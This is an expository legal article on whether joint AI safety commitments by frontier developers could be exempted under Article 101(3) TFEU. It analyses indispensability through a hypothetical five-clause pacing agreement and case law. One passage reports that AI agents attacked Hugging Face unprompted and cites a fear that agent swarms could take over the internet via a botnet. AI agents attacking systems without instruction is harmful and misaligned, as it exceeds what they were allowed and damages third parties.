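# Whether joint AI safety commitments are indispensable under EU competition law

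## The EU rule on agreements between competitors and the AI safety commitments proposed

The main EU competition rule on agreements between companies is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Article 101(1) prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but Article 101(3) allows such an agreement if it meets four conditions. One of them, indispensability, requires that the agreement and each restriction in it be reasonably necessary to achieve the benefit the parties claim, with no practicable, less restrictive way to achieve it.

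The indispensability condition began to matter for artificial intelligence in 2026. The heads of several frontier AI developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability) said publicly that their industry should slow down so that safety work can catch up. Such a slowdown might rest on joint commitments, which are safety undertakings that rival developers give one another rather than policies that each adopts alone. But a joint commitment to test models before release, or to hold them back, is also an agreement between competitors. Whether EU law would allow it depends largely on whether the developers could have achieved the same safety without it.

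### What Article 101(1) prohibits

Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examined fourteen proposed forms of cooperation between AI companies under EU law. They also set out the basic rule, under which a breach has four elements. First, there must be an agreement between independent companies, a decision of their association, or a looser "concerted practice". Second, it must be capable of affecting trade between member states. Third, its "object or effect" must be to restrict competition. Fourth, the effect on competition must be appreciable, so the rule does not cover trivial arrangements.

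Companies have an "agreement" under the rule if they reach a meeting of minds about how they will behave. A gentlemen's agreement or a simple understanding is enough, even if the companies never carry it out. Running the arrangement through a non-profit body would do little to avoid the rule, because a non-profit counts as an "undertaking" (the treaty's word for a business) if it does something that a private company could do for money. Hua and Belfield expect EU law to treat an association of AI companies as an undertaking.

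The words "object or effect" separate two kinds of case. Some agreements are by their nature so harmful to competition that an authority need not show that any harm followed. These restrict competition "by object". Price fixing is the standard example. Hua and Belfield also list limits on output or sales, payments to a competitor to delay a competing product, and exchanges of information that reduce uncertainty about what a competitor will do. For other agreements, an authority has to study their effects on the market. Parties to a by-object restriction may still argue for an exemption, but they will find it difficult to get one.

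An agreement that breaches the rule is automatically void under Article 101(2), so no party can enforce it in court. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, and customers can also sue for damages. EU competition law applies to American, Chinese and other foreign companies if they have activities or customers in the EU, or if their conduct otherwise affects EU trade. It would therefore apply to four developers who signed a pact in San Francisco and sold subscriptions in Munich.

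### The four conditions for exemption

Article 101(3) sets these conditions:

1. The agreement must improve the production or distribution of goods, or promote technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers must get a fair share of the resulting benefit.
3. The agreement may impose only those restrictions that are indispensable to the benefit.
4. The agreement must not make it possible for the parties to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

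An agreement has to meet all four conditions. The companies bear the burden of proof and must provide what the EU's Court of Justice calls "convincing arguments and evidence". Hua and Belfield explain that for the first condition alone, the companies have to show what the benefit is, how the agreement causes it, how likely and how large it is, and when it will arrive. This is hard to show for a safety agreement, because its best outcome is that a disaster doesn't happen.

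The fourth condition, that the agreement must not eliminate competition, is also hard to meet. An agreement to slow down works better when it binds more of the leading developers, but that leaves less competition outside it. Developers could therefore show that a restriction is indispensable and still lose the case. A restriction that is not indispensable cannot be exempted, however large its safety benefit.

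In 2004 the Commission, which enforces the competition rules at EU level, stopped exempting individual agreements in advance, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Companies now assess their own agreements and defend that assessment if challenged. Constantin adds that the only soft safe harbour the Commission has since written for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

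An agreement can, in principle, avoid the four conditions of Article 101(3) by falling outside Article 101(1). In *Wouters*, a 2002 case, the Court of Justice held that a Dutch bar rule did so because it could reasonably be considered necessary for the proper practice of the legal profession. Hua and Belfield mention the case as a possible alternative for AI cooperation, but they note that the arrangement in *Wouters* had a public-law character. Rules that four companies wrote for themselves would lack that character, so Article 101(3) is the more natural basis for defending them.

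### September 2026

The question became practical on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

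In the essay, "pacing" means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outsiders confirm they have done so, but it does not mean halting training. Amodei proposed three steps. Each developer would first give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the democracies would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to taking the first step immediately and unilaterally. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination in the second step are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

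In his essay, Amodei sought support from the US government and did not mention Europe. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that he asked the government either to mediate safety talks between competitors or to permit them through a narrow waiver from antitrust law (the American name for competition law).

Rivals answered within hours. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, posted "Dario is right." *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a critical commentary, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also agreed, but it does not quote his reply. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day,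 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports their claim that the four companies agreed to slow the rate at which they improve competing products, contrary to section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against such agreements. The plaintiffs want an injunction and treble damages. They rely on no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and argue that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk.

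The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, but others have come closer to doing so. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. The suspicion is reasonable, since a company in the lead has an obvious interest in everyone keeping their current positions. But under Article 101(3), an agreement can pass only if the developers could not have got the same benefit with less restriction, whatever their motives.

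Both the waiver and the lawsuit concern American law, and neither would bind a European authority. American courts treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output as unlawful in itself, but under EU law even a by-object restriction could in theory be exempted. The developers could therefore at least argue for an exemption in Brussels.

When Constantin wrote on 12 September, no developer had asked the Commission for clearance, and no EU authority or court appears to have ruled on an AI safety agreement of this kind since. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, gave political encouragement on 16 September, when she said that the EU would convene AI labs to discuss how public authorities can help them pace frontier AI development, as reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*. But her speech was not a competition decision.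 Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic are also investigating the risk that a few companies monopolise key parts of the AI industry, according to Bologa (2026) in *AI Antitrust*. That is a different concern, but it is unlikely to make them more lenient about agreements between leading developers.

### An example agreement

The public statements of September are too vague to test against a legal condition that applies restriction by restriction. It helps to have a text. Suppose that four frontier AI developers, all with customers in the EU, sign an agreement with five clauses:

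1. **Tests.** The four use common tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and share the safety results.
2. **Safeguards.** None of them releases a model without an agreed minimum of safeguards.
3. **Release.** None of them releases a model above a set capability threshold until an outside evaluator has confirmed that the safeguards work.
4. **Pace.** The capability of their models may grow only at an agreed maximum rate, and a developer that exceeds the rate pauses.
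5. **Enforcement.** Outsiders verify compliance, and a developer that breaks the agreement pays a financial penalty.

No one has signed such a document. Its common standards, limits on pace and outside verification are close to those in Amodei's essay, but the essay does not include the financial penalty.

Clause 4 is the clearest restriction of competition. Article 101(1)(b) gives agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment" as an example of what is forbidden, and a cap on capability growth literally limits technical development. If one of the four developers made a breakthrough that would put its next model well beyond the agreed rate, clause 4 would require it to pause instead of training the model, selling it and taking customers from the other three. Its customers would have to use a weaker model, and the other three could be confident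 that it would not pull ahead of them. The plaintiffs in *Buist* complain of essentially the same thing. A developer would struggle to persuade an authority that clause 4 is not a restriction by object.

Under clause 3, if a developer finishes a model on 1 March and the evaluator needs ten weeks, customers wait until 10 May for a product that already exists. That limits production and markets for as long as the check lasts. The clause resembles a deal to delay the launch of a competing product, which Hua and Belfield list as a by-object restriction. It differs in that no one pays a developer to wait, and a developer whose safeguards are ready can shorten the delay. Much would depend on who the evaluator is and how long the evaluator is allowed to take.

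The remaining clauses appear milder. Clause 2 stops the developers from competing by selling a cheaper or faster model with weaker safeguards, but leaves them free to compete on everything above the minimum. The common tests in clause 1 restrict very little by themselves. Sharing the results is riskier. If a developer shares how well an unreleased model can hack, rivals also learn roughly how good the model is, and perhaps how soon it will be on sale. Such information reduces uncertainty about a competitor's next move. Whether clause 1 is harmless would depend on what the developers share, when, and with whom.

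Clause 5 enforces the other clauses through monitoring and punishment, and does not itself withhold anything from the market. An authority would notice that cartels also rely on monitoring and punishment. But enforcement could count in the clause's favour if the developers can show that none of them would keep an unenforced promise while its rivals might be breaking theirs.

The agreement therefore needs an exemption, especially for clause 4, and the developers would have to justify each restriction separately. Amodei's essay already contains their central argument, that coordinated pacing gives developers time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage. The same essay also presents a difficulty for that argument, because Anthropic took on outside evaluators alone and OpenAI promised to match it the same day, with no waiver or penalty clause. By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier,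 Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was proposing that legislation impose speed limits on AI development, which would replace clause 4's private rule with a public one. If developers can act alone, or a legislature can act for all of them, an authority will ask whether the public could have the same safety without the agreement, or with a less restrictive one.

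## What "indispensable" means in EU competition law

"Indispensable" has a looser meaning in EU competition law than in ordinary English, where it describes something nobody can manage without. The fullest explanation is in guidelines that the Commission issued in April 2004, a few days before it stopped exempting agreements one by one. Under these guidelines, companies must show that the agreement as a whole is reasonably necessary, and then that each restriction in it is too.

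The Commission has hardly used this test in practice. In *The Undue Reliance on Article 101(3) TFEU* (2023), Bellis, a Brussels competition lawyer, writes that the Commission had not based any individual decision on Article 101(3) since 2004, and calls the provision in effect "a dead letter". That is a little too strong, because the Commission built the sustainability chapter of its *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) on the same framework, national courts can apply the exemption, and the EU's Court of Justice still interprets it. But developers who wanted to defend a safety agreement would have no recent Commission decision to use as a model. Older decisions would not help much, since by Bellis's account the Commission used to check the four conditions only perfunctorily.

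### The agreement as a whole

The companies must show there was no other "economically practicable and less restrictive" way to obtain the benefit. An alternative is less restrictive if it leaves more competition in place. It is economically practicable if these companies could realistically carry it out, given their market and their costs. The Commission looks in particular at whether each company could have obtained the benefit on its own, and whether a less restrictive agreement would have been enough.

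A less restrictive alternative rules out an agreement only if it would deliver substantially the same benefit. In an example from the guidelines, two manufacturers put their production technologies into a joint venture and expect to save a further 5% of production costs as their staff learn from each other. Licensing the technologies and producing separately would have restricted competition less, but the manufacturers would not have shared their experience so easily. The joint venture therefore probably meets the indispensability test.

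The benefit can be greater safety rather than a lower cost. Another example in the guidelines is a joint venture to develop a tyre made of separate cells, which is safer because one puncture does not deflate it. The Commission accepts this added safety as an objective benefit, so safer AI models could presumably count too.

The Commission's guidelines do not require companies to consider "hypothetical or theoretical alternatives", and the Commission says it will not second-guess their business judgment. It intervenes only where it is reasonably clear that realistic and attainable alternatives exist. If an alternative looks realistic and significantly less restrictive, the companies have to explain why it would be significantly less efficient. This approach is fairly generous to companies, but the guidelines do not bind the courts, so a judge hearing a customer's claim for damages could be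 stricter.

### Each restriction in it

Even when an agreement is necessary, some of its clauses may not be. Under the guidelines, a restriction is indispensable if, without it, the benefit would disappear, shrink significantly or become significantly less likely. The companies have to justify both the type of restriction and its severity. In the example agreement, the four developers would need one argument for capping capability growth at all and another for capping it at the agreed rate.

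The Commission compares the benefits with and without the restriction, so a developer would not help its case by saying that it would never have signed without the cap.

In a second example in the guidelines, about frozen pizza, the Commission assesses each restriction in an agreement separately. A pizza producer gives a wholesaler the exclusive right to distribute its products in one country, which cuts distribution costs by 30%. The producer also makes its distributors elsewhere agree not to seek out customers in that country ("active" sales) or fill unsolicited orders from there ("passive" sales). The ban on active sales is probably indispensable, because without it other distributors could benefit from the wholesaler's advertising without paying for it ("free-riding"), and the wholesaler would have less reason to advertise. The ban on passive sales would be indispensable only in exceptional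 circumstances, and the Commission sees none here.

The test is stricter for more severe restrictions, which makes clause 4, the limit on pace, harder to justify. The Commission considers restrictions it classes as "hardcore" unlikely to pass.

Other parts of the guidelines are more helpful to the developers. The Commission considers the parties' risks and incentives, and it accepts that a restriction may be necessary to keep them all working towards the goal. It also accepts that a restriction may be indispensable only for a time, and the exemption then lasts only that long. A pause that is necessary until a developer has adequate safeguards could lose its exemption at that point.

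### Sooner or cheaper

An agreement can pass the indispensability test even if the companies would eventually have reached the same goal without it. The Commission recognises benefits that companies could have achieved separately "only with substantial delay or at higher cost". When it considers a less restrictive alternative, it therefore also asks how soon the companies would have obtained the benefit under that alternative.

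Suppose that each of the four developers, working alone, would need three years to build a reliable defence against the theft of its models, and that together they would need one. The benefit of the agreement is then getting the defence two years sooner, and the agreement has to be necessary for that benefit. Timing could matter a great deal in AI. Amodei feared an attack within six to twelve months, and a safeguard that arrived in three years would be useless against it.

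To show that a restriction is "indispensable", the companies have to show only that nothing less restrictive would work nearly as well or as soon. This is much looser than the dictionary meaning, which would require them to show that nothing else would work.

The "cheaper" half of the rule is of limited use to AI developers. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-333/21 European Superleague Company* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union repeated that a benefit must be an objective advantage and that an advantage to the parties themselves is not enough. An agreement to slow down would save each developer a great deal of money on computing power, but that saving would count only if it benefited users, for example through more safety research or lower prices.

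### The counterfactual

Both parts of the test depend on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the agreement or without one of its restrictions. *MasterCard and Others v Commission* (2014) is the leading case on how realistic the counterfactual must be. It concerned the fee that a shop's bank pays to a cardholder's bank when a customer pays by card. MasterCard set a default fee, and the shops ultimately bore the cost. *Commission welcomes Court judgment* (European Commission, 2014) notes that cardholders generally do not know these fees exist.

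MasterCard argued that its payment system needed the default fee. Without it, a cardholder's bank could demand any fee it liked from a shop's bank that had already accepted the card. The Commission replied that MasterCard could forbid banks to set a fee after the card had been accepted. MasterCard objected that nobody would adopt such a rule unless a regulator forced them to.

The Court of Justice held that a counterfactual must suit the question at hand and must not be unrealistic. To assess whether the system could function without the fee, the Commission could rely on any realistic alternative, even one that MasterCard would not have chosen. The likelihood of the alternative coming about also mattered when the question was whether the fee restricted competition. A commentator in Competition Bulletin (2014) wrote that the Court did not make clear how plausible a counterfactual must be for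 this second purpose, except that it must be more plausible than for the first.

The Court was not deciding whether indispensability under Article 101(3) depends on what companies *could* do without an agreement or on what they *would* do, and the answer could determine an AI case. Each developer could wait for an outside evaluator before releasing a model even if its rivals did not, but it is much less certain that it would. If an authority may rely on what developers could do, it can easily object to almost any joint commitment by saying that each of them could act alone. But if it has to consider what they would do, the developers can argue that competitive pressure would stop them from acting alone.

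The developers' argument appears stronger. Under the 2004 guidelines, the Commission is to consider "business realities" and the parties' incentives, and an alternative that no company would choose fits poorly with both. In *Superleague*, the Court of Justice said the comparison is with alternatives that "might genuinely be envisaged". That wording excludes fanciful alternatives but does not clearly require an alternative to be likely. An opponent could also cite *MasterCard* for the view that a realistic possibility is enough.

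*Superleague* concerned rules set by FIFA and UEFA, which govern football worldwide and in Europe. They required clubs to get their approval before playing in a new competition, and threatened clubs and players who disobeyed with sanctions. The company behind the proposed Super League challenged these rules. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) announced in its press release, *The FIFA and UEFA rules on prior approval of interclub football competitions*, that the rules were contrary to EU law. It left the Spanish court that had referred the case to decide whether the rules could still qualify for exemption, and explained how to decide this.

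To decide whether the rules were indispensable, the Spanish court had to compare their effects with those of the alternatives and determine whether less restrictive measures could achieve the same gains. It could not reject the rules merely because it preferred another measure that was no less restrictive of competition. An authority in an AI case would be under the same limit. Even if it thought the developers' scheme was clumsy, a better scheme that held models back for just as long would not be a reason to refuse the exemption.

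The Court did not discuss timing, but a gain that arrives two years late is arguably not the same gain, so the Court's formula is compatible with the "sooner" argument in the guidelines.

### What the companies have to prove

The companies do not have to prove their case with certainty, a standard that comes from a dispute over medicines. In March 1998 GlaxoSmithKline introduced sales conditions in Spain that charged wholesalers more for a medicine if they exported it than if they resold it at home. The conditions covered 82 products, according to *EU Court tells Commission to review GSK imports veto* (PharmaTimes, 2009). Spain kept its medicine prices low by regulation, and the company wanted to stop wholesalers from reselling cheap Spanish stock in countries such as the United Kingdom. It claimed that the higher export prices would benefit consumers in the long term by funding research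 (Centre for Competition Policy, 2009).

The Commission refused GlaxoSmithKline an exemption. In 2006 the lower EU court found that the Commission had not taken proper account of the company's evidence, particularly on innovation (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release). Three years later the higher court agreed, and the Commission had to reconsider (European Court of Justice, 2009). Although its prices infringed the basic prohibition, GlaxoSmithKline had won the right to a proper examination of its economic evidence, but not an exemption.

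The case was mainly about whether the benefit existed, but the Court of Justice repeated the case's rules on proof in *Superleague*. Companies must show their benefit with "a sufficient degree of probability". If their evidence is strong enough to call for an answer and the other side fails to refute it, a court may find that they have met their burden of proof. AI developers would therefore not have to prove that a disaster would be certain without their agreement.

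Developers would have to quantify the benefit. FIFA and UEFA defended their rules as serving sporting merit and solidarity between clubs. The Court accepted that such aims might be legitimate but still required proof of "genuine, quantifiable efficiency gains" large enough to make up for the harm to competition. Testimony that advanced AI is extremely dangerous would, alone, fall well short of this. A developer would need to estimate how far the agreement reduced a particular risk, using a defensible method. No method for this is generally accepted yet, and the estimate is hardest to make for the worst risks, which have no track record.

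*MasterCard* also limits which benefits companies may count. The banks pointed to the advantages of the whole card system, but the system could function without the default fee, so the Court of Justice counted only the advantages of the fee itself. The banks had not shown that the fee brought shops appreciable benefits, and benefits to cardholders alone could not justify it. Similarly, developers could not justify a cap on capability growth by citing the benefits of a testing programme that would run without the cap.

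### Ancillary restraints and the *Wouters* exception

Indispensability is easy to confuse with two other tests of necessity. Both determine whether a restriction falls under Article 101(1) at all, and so whether it needs an exemption.

One test concerns ancillary restraints, which are restrictions attached to a larger operation that does not itself harm competition. A typical example is a franchisor's rules to protect the chain's common identity, without which the chain could not work properly. Such a restraint must be "objectively necessary" to the operation and proportionate to it. MasterCard argued that it was enough if the operation would be difficult without the restraint, and the Commission's 2004 guidelines contained the phrase "difficult or impossible". The Court of Justice rejected this argument and held that the operation must be impossible without the restraint, not just harder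 or less profitable.

Objective necessity is much harder to show than indispensability, which requires only that a significant benefit would be lost without the restriction. If the four developers argued that their shared testing programme was the main operation and clause 4 was ancillary to it, they would lose, because they could run the tests without limiting the pace of development. They might have a stronger argument for an obligation to keep one another's test results confidential, if no developer could safely take part without it.

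The guidelines contain an example of objective necessity that sounds close to AI safety, but it gives little help to four rivals who restrain one another. In the example, a supplier may forbid all its distributors to sell a dangerous product to certain kinds of customer if this is objectively necessary for safety or health. The supplier is restricting how others resell its own product, not agreeing on restrictions with its competitors.

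The other test comes from *Wouters*, the Dutch bar case, and from *Meca-Medina*, a 2006 case about the International Olympic Committee's anti-doping rules. Those rules made it an offence for an athlete to exceed a set level of nandrolone, a steroid. They limited competition between athletes, but the Court of Justice placed them outside Article 101(1) because they protected fair sport and athletes' health. Under the test as the Court restated it in *Superleague*, the restriction must serve a legitimate public interest, the means must be genuinely necessary for that interest, and competition must be limited no more than necessary.

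At first sight, this route suits AI developers well. The minimum safeguards in clause 2 of the example agreement resemble an anti-doping rule, since they set a limit that protects people's health and leave everyone free to compete within it. Developers would also not have to show quantifiable efficiency gains. Bellis preferred this route for sustainability agreements because it leaves more room to consider benefits for society as a whole.

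Bellis published that argument in December 2023, and on 21 December the Court considerably narrowed the scope of the *Wouters* test. In *Superleague* it held that the test does not apply to restrictions by object, however legitimate their aims. Such restrictions can be lawful only under Article 101(3), whose conditions the Court called more stringent. Clause 4 looks like a restriction by object, so it would almost certainly have to meet those conditions. Clause 2 might still qualify under *Wouters*, but the Court said that the test applies "in particular" to rules of professional and sporting associations, and four companies with a contract are not obviously such an association.

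### The test applied to clause 3

In the earlier illustration, clause 3 kept a finished model off the market for ten weeks while an outside evaluator checked its safeguards. The claimed benefit would be that the developer can repair any weak safeguards the evaluator finds before the model is released.

For the agreement as a whole, the counterfactual is a market in which the four developers have no agreement. They would need evidence of what they would do in that market, such as past release decisions, internal documents and the results of earlier evaluations. Suppose the four release eight models a year between them, and the evaluator would find a serious fault in two. Suppose also that without an agreement they would still have waited for the evaluator before releasing six of the eight, including one of the faulty ones. The agreement's benefit is then one fault caught in time, not two.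 Its harm to competition is also smaller, because it delays only the two models that would otherwise have been released without waiting.

The developers would also have to show that each realistic alternative would catch significantly fewer faults, or catch them significantly later. Each developer could publicly promise, on its own, to wait for the evaluator. A public authority could require the check. Or the four developers could agree only that the evaluator will publish its findings on the day of release, and leave customers to decide.

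Next, the developers would have to justify clause 3 on its own. The counterfactual changes because the other four clauses stay in force. The developers still run common tests, and clause 2 still forbids them to release a model without the minimum safeguards. So they would have to prove that some of them would break clause 2, or wrongly believe they had complied with it, and that this would not be discovered in time under the other clauses.

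The alternatives are narrower here, and each would call for different evidence:

- **Checking after release.** The evaluator could start work on release day, and the developer could withdraw the model if it failed. The developers would have to show that serious harm could occur in those ten weeks, or that withdrawal would come too late. That is easier to show for a model whose weights anyone can download than for one that runs only on the developer's own servers.
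- **A limited release.** The developer could sell the model to a small group of vetted customers during the check. The developers would have to show that even this was too dangerous, or that they could not vet customers reliably.
- **A deadline.** The developer could be free to release after four weeks if the evaluator had found nothing. The developers would have to show how often evaluators find serious faults in the last six weeks.

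If any of these alternatives restricts competition less and achieves substantially the same safety, clause 3 fails as drafted, even if the rest of the agreement survives. An authority would not need to prefer that alternative as policy.

### Hua and Belfield on the need for cooperation

Hua and Belfield start from the premise that cooperation between competing companies is "likely necessary" to develop AI safely, citing the danger of a race for technological superiority. They recommend that companies design their cooperation to stay outside Article 101(1) or rely on the exemption. They conclude that carefully structured cooperation should not raise serious competition concerns.

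Hua and Belfield wrote this in 2021, and later case law makes their conclusion look optimistic for the more restrictive kinds of agreement. After *Superleague*, parties cannot rely on *Wouters* to justify a restriction by object, so they need the exemption. A general need for cooperation is not enough to meet its terms, because an authority compares the particular measure with its alternatives. The forms of cooperation that Hua and Belfield discuss would fare very differently under that comparison.

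Incident sharing is expected to benefit every company involved. A developer cannot find out by itself what went wrong inside a rival's laboratory, so some arrangement between developers is necessary. A competition authority would mostly ask about the details, such as whether the developers could send reports to an independent body that removed the commercial information.

The Assist Clause is a much harder case. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI undertook to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that is close to building artificial general intelligence. Hua and Belfield acknowledge that a company might effectively have to shut down or fundamentally change its business, but argue that the extreme risks of advanced AI can justify this. Those risks may well be a good reason for a company to give up its profits, but they are not enough for an exemption, because under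 *Superleague* even a very worthy aim does not replace proof of the gains. An authority would also ask why the company could not lend its safety researchers to the leading project and keep competing.

Hua and Belfield also call responsible development "an essential competitive parameter" for AI companies, and point out that companies which fall short can suffer severe commercial harm. They offer this as a reason to think that cooperation is feasible, but it could also weaken the developers' case that a joint commitment is indispensable. If customers reward safe developers and abandon unsafe ones, each developer already has a reason to invest in safety without an agreement, and a joint commitment adds less. The developers would have to show that the reward is too small, perhaps because customers cannot judge how safe a model is, or because much of the harm would fall on people who never bought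 it.

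## First-mover disadvantage in sustainability agreements

Developers defending a joint commitment would probably borrow an argument from environmental agreements. A company that makes its products greener before its rivals do may bear costs that the rivals avoid or exploit. Each company expects this and waits, so none acts until they all agree to act together. Competition lawyers call this first-mover disadvantage. The European Commission accepted a version of the argument in 2023, in the sustainability chapter of its guidelines on agreements between competitors.

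That chapter applies to AI safety at most by analogy. The Commission's worked examples concern cereal boxes, fruit, clothing, processed food and washing machines. A developer could argue that preventing an AI catastrophe also belongs in the chapter because it protects future generations. EU institutions use "sustainability" in the United Nations' broad sense, which is economic and social as well as environmental, according to *Green Rules, Fragmented Fields* (Galli and Santoni, 2026). But the paper traces the legal case for taking sustainability into account mainly to Article 11 TFEU, which requires the EU to build environmental protection into all its policies. No treaty article does the same for AI safety.

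The analogy is still worth making because, in this chapter, the Commission applies the ordinary indispensability test of Article 101(3) to markets that fail, and markets can fail for reasons unrelated to the environment.

### When the Commission considers cooperation necessary

The Commission starts from the view that each company should decide for itself how to become more sustainable. If customers value the result, the market will reward good decisions and punish bad ones. Cooperation is therefore generally not indispensable where there is demand for sustainable products.

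Companies can rebut this presumption by showing, as under the general test, that an agreement reaches the goal sooner or at lower cost. The Commission adds in a footnote that even when customers are willing to pay, companies may need an agreement to overcome a first-mover disadvantage or to reach an efficient scale. So a developer whose customers ask for safe models would start in a weaker position, but it would not automatically lose.

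The Commission accepts several reasons why individual decisions might not be enough. One is that consumers misjudge the product. They may know too little about it, or give too much weight to an immediate price rise and too little to a later benefit. Packaging is the Commission's simplest illustration. Cereal makers sell in ever larger boxes because shoppers take a big box for a better buy. Since all of them do it, their market shares hardly change, and they end up using about 15% more packaging than they need. A producer that shrank its boxes alone would seem to be selling less cereal. (In this example the producers do not even need an exemption, because a joint limit on empty space barely affects competition.)

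Another reason is externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people outside the transaction. A buyer may refuse to pay more for a product made with clean but costly technology, because most of the benefit goes to other people. The Commission accepts that companies may in that case need to agree to phase out the polluting technology.

Cooperation can also be necessary because one company may be too small to cover the fixed costs of designing a label, running it and checking that companies comply.

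The Commission uses "first mover disadvantage" in a narrow sense. It says that an agreement may be necessary "in an initial phase" to prevent free-riding on the investment needed to promote a sustainable product and inform consumers about it. In the footnoted example, a company pays to market a new sustainable product. Once consumers know about it and want it, competitors bring out their own versions without paying for the launch.

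This example is narrow. The first mover invests in marketing, competitors arrive once demand exists, and the problem is limited to the launch. The Commission does not mention a company that loses customers because its greener product costs more to make.

Even where cooperation is necessary, the Commission limits what the companies may agree. A common minimum standard is generally enough, because each company can still exceed it. Companies that want to ban one another from selling anything outside the standard must show why a label alone would not work. Clause 2 of the example agreement, which sets minimum safeguards, has the form the Commission prefers. Clause 4 does not, because it caps capability, which customers pay for. An authority would look at what Clause 4 stops the developers from selling, even if they described it as a minimum level of caution.

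### Three problems with the same name

People use "first-mover disadvantage" for at least three market problems, each of which would justify a different agreement. Galli and Santoni also use it to criticize competition law itself, because the law creates a difference in legal risk. A company that agrees with rivals to phase out a dirty input may be fined, while a company that undercuts its greener rivals usually won't be.

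Rivals free-ride on an investment when one company pays to develop or launch something and they use the result without paying. The Commission calls this problem first-mover disadvantage.

A company that moves first can lose customers to a cheaper rival because its greener product costs more to make, even if no rival copies it. *When to give the green light to green agreements* (2021), an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, explains that first-mover disadvantage arises because consumers may not want to pay for green products as long as cheaper "grey" ones remain on sale. The Commission has no separate name for this problem, and higher costs alone are not enough. If customers understand the products and still prefer the cheaper one, and their choice affects nobody else, the market is working as it should. The companies have to show that customers misjudge the product or that part of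 the harm falls on others.

No buyer pays to avoid the harm, because it falls on outsiders. The Commission calls such harm a negative externality and the gain from reducing it a "collective benefit".

The second and third problems often occur together. Suppose a safer AI model costs 2 more per customer. Each customer values the extra safety at 1, and other people gain a total of 3 for each customer who uses the model. Society would gain 4 per customer at a cost of 2, but a developer that raised its price by 2 would lose customers to a rival. If every developer switched to the safer model and raised its price, customers would have no cheaper model to switch to.

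To solve this problem, an agreement has to remove the cheaper product from the market, so it has to cover most of the market. The Commission gives the example of ten washing-machine producers, two of which agree to drop their more polluting models. Customers can still buy such models from the other eight. The Commission calls this "free-riding" too, although the eight are not using anything the two have paid for.

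Even if the agreement is indispensable, it might fail EU law's separate requirement that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit. In the illustration, each customer pays 2 for something worth 1. The Commission counts benefits to outsiders only if the customers largely belong to the group that gains, as drivers do when the air gets cleaner. The developers could easily show this overlap for a catastrophe that threatened everyone, but they would still have to show that the customers' own share of the benefit outweighed the price increase.

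### Free-riding in numbers

Free-riding is the easiest of the three to calculate. Suppose either of two rivals could launch a safer product at a cost of 10, creating demand worth 16. If the other follows at once and takes half of that demand, the first mover gets 8 − 10 = −2 and the follower gets 8. Both therefore wait and get nothing. If they share the cost, each gets 8 − 5 = 3.

The conclusion changes if the first mover can keep more of the demand. A head start might let it build a reputation or sign long contracts before the rival is ready. If it keeps 12, it earns 12 − 10 = 2 by launching alone, so the agreement is not needed for the launch.

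| Demand the first mover keeps | First mover's gain | Follower's gain | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −2 | 8 | Nobody launches |
| 12 | 2 | 4 | Launching alone pays, but following pays more |
| 14 | 4 | 2 | Each wants to be first |

In the middle row, a company would rather launch than see no launch, so an opponent of the agreement can argue that one of them will launch without it. But each company would do even better as the follower, so both may hold back for a while in the hope that the other goes first. An agreement could then bring the launch forward, and the Commission counts a benefit that arrives sooner. The companies would need evidence of how long the delay would last without an agreement.

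With these numbers, the first mover needs to keep more than 10 of the 16, or 62.5% of the demand, to make a profit. Above 13, it earns more than the follower and so has a first-mover advantage. Showing that rivals would benefit is therefore not enough, and an authority would also want to know how quickly rivals could copy the product and how many customers would stay with the company that launched it.

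Even when no company would launch alone, these figures justify only sharing the cost of the launch, not withdrawing their older products, fixing prices or slowing down development. The justification also ends once the companies have spent the 10 and customers know the product, because there is no launch cost left to avoid. This is presumably why the Commission limits the argument to an initial phase.

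### The economists' objection

Some economists doubt that this kind of deadlock is common in practice. Maarten Pieter Schinkel, an economist at the University of Amsterdam, commented on the Commission's draft in his April 2022 *Response to the public consultation of the "draft revised Horizontal Guidelines"* (Schinkel, 2022). He complains that supporters of sustainability agreements mention first-mover disadvantage "time and again, and quite loosely", and rarely explain what would cause it.

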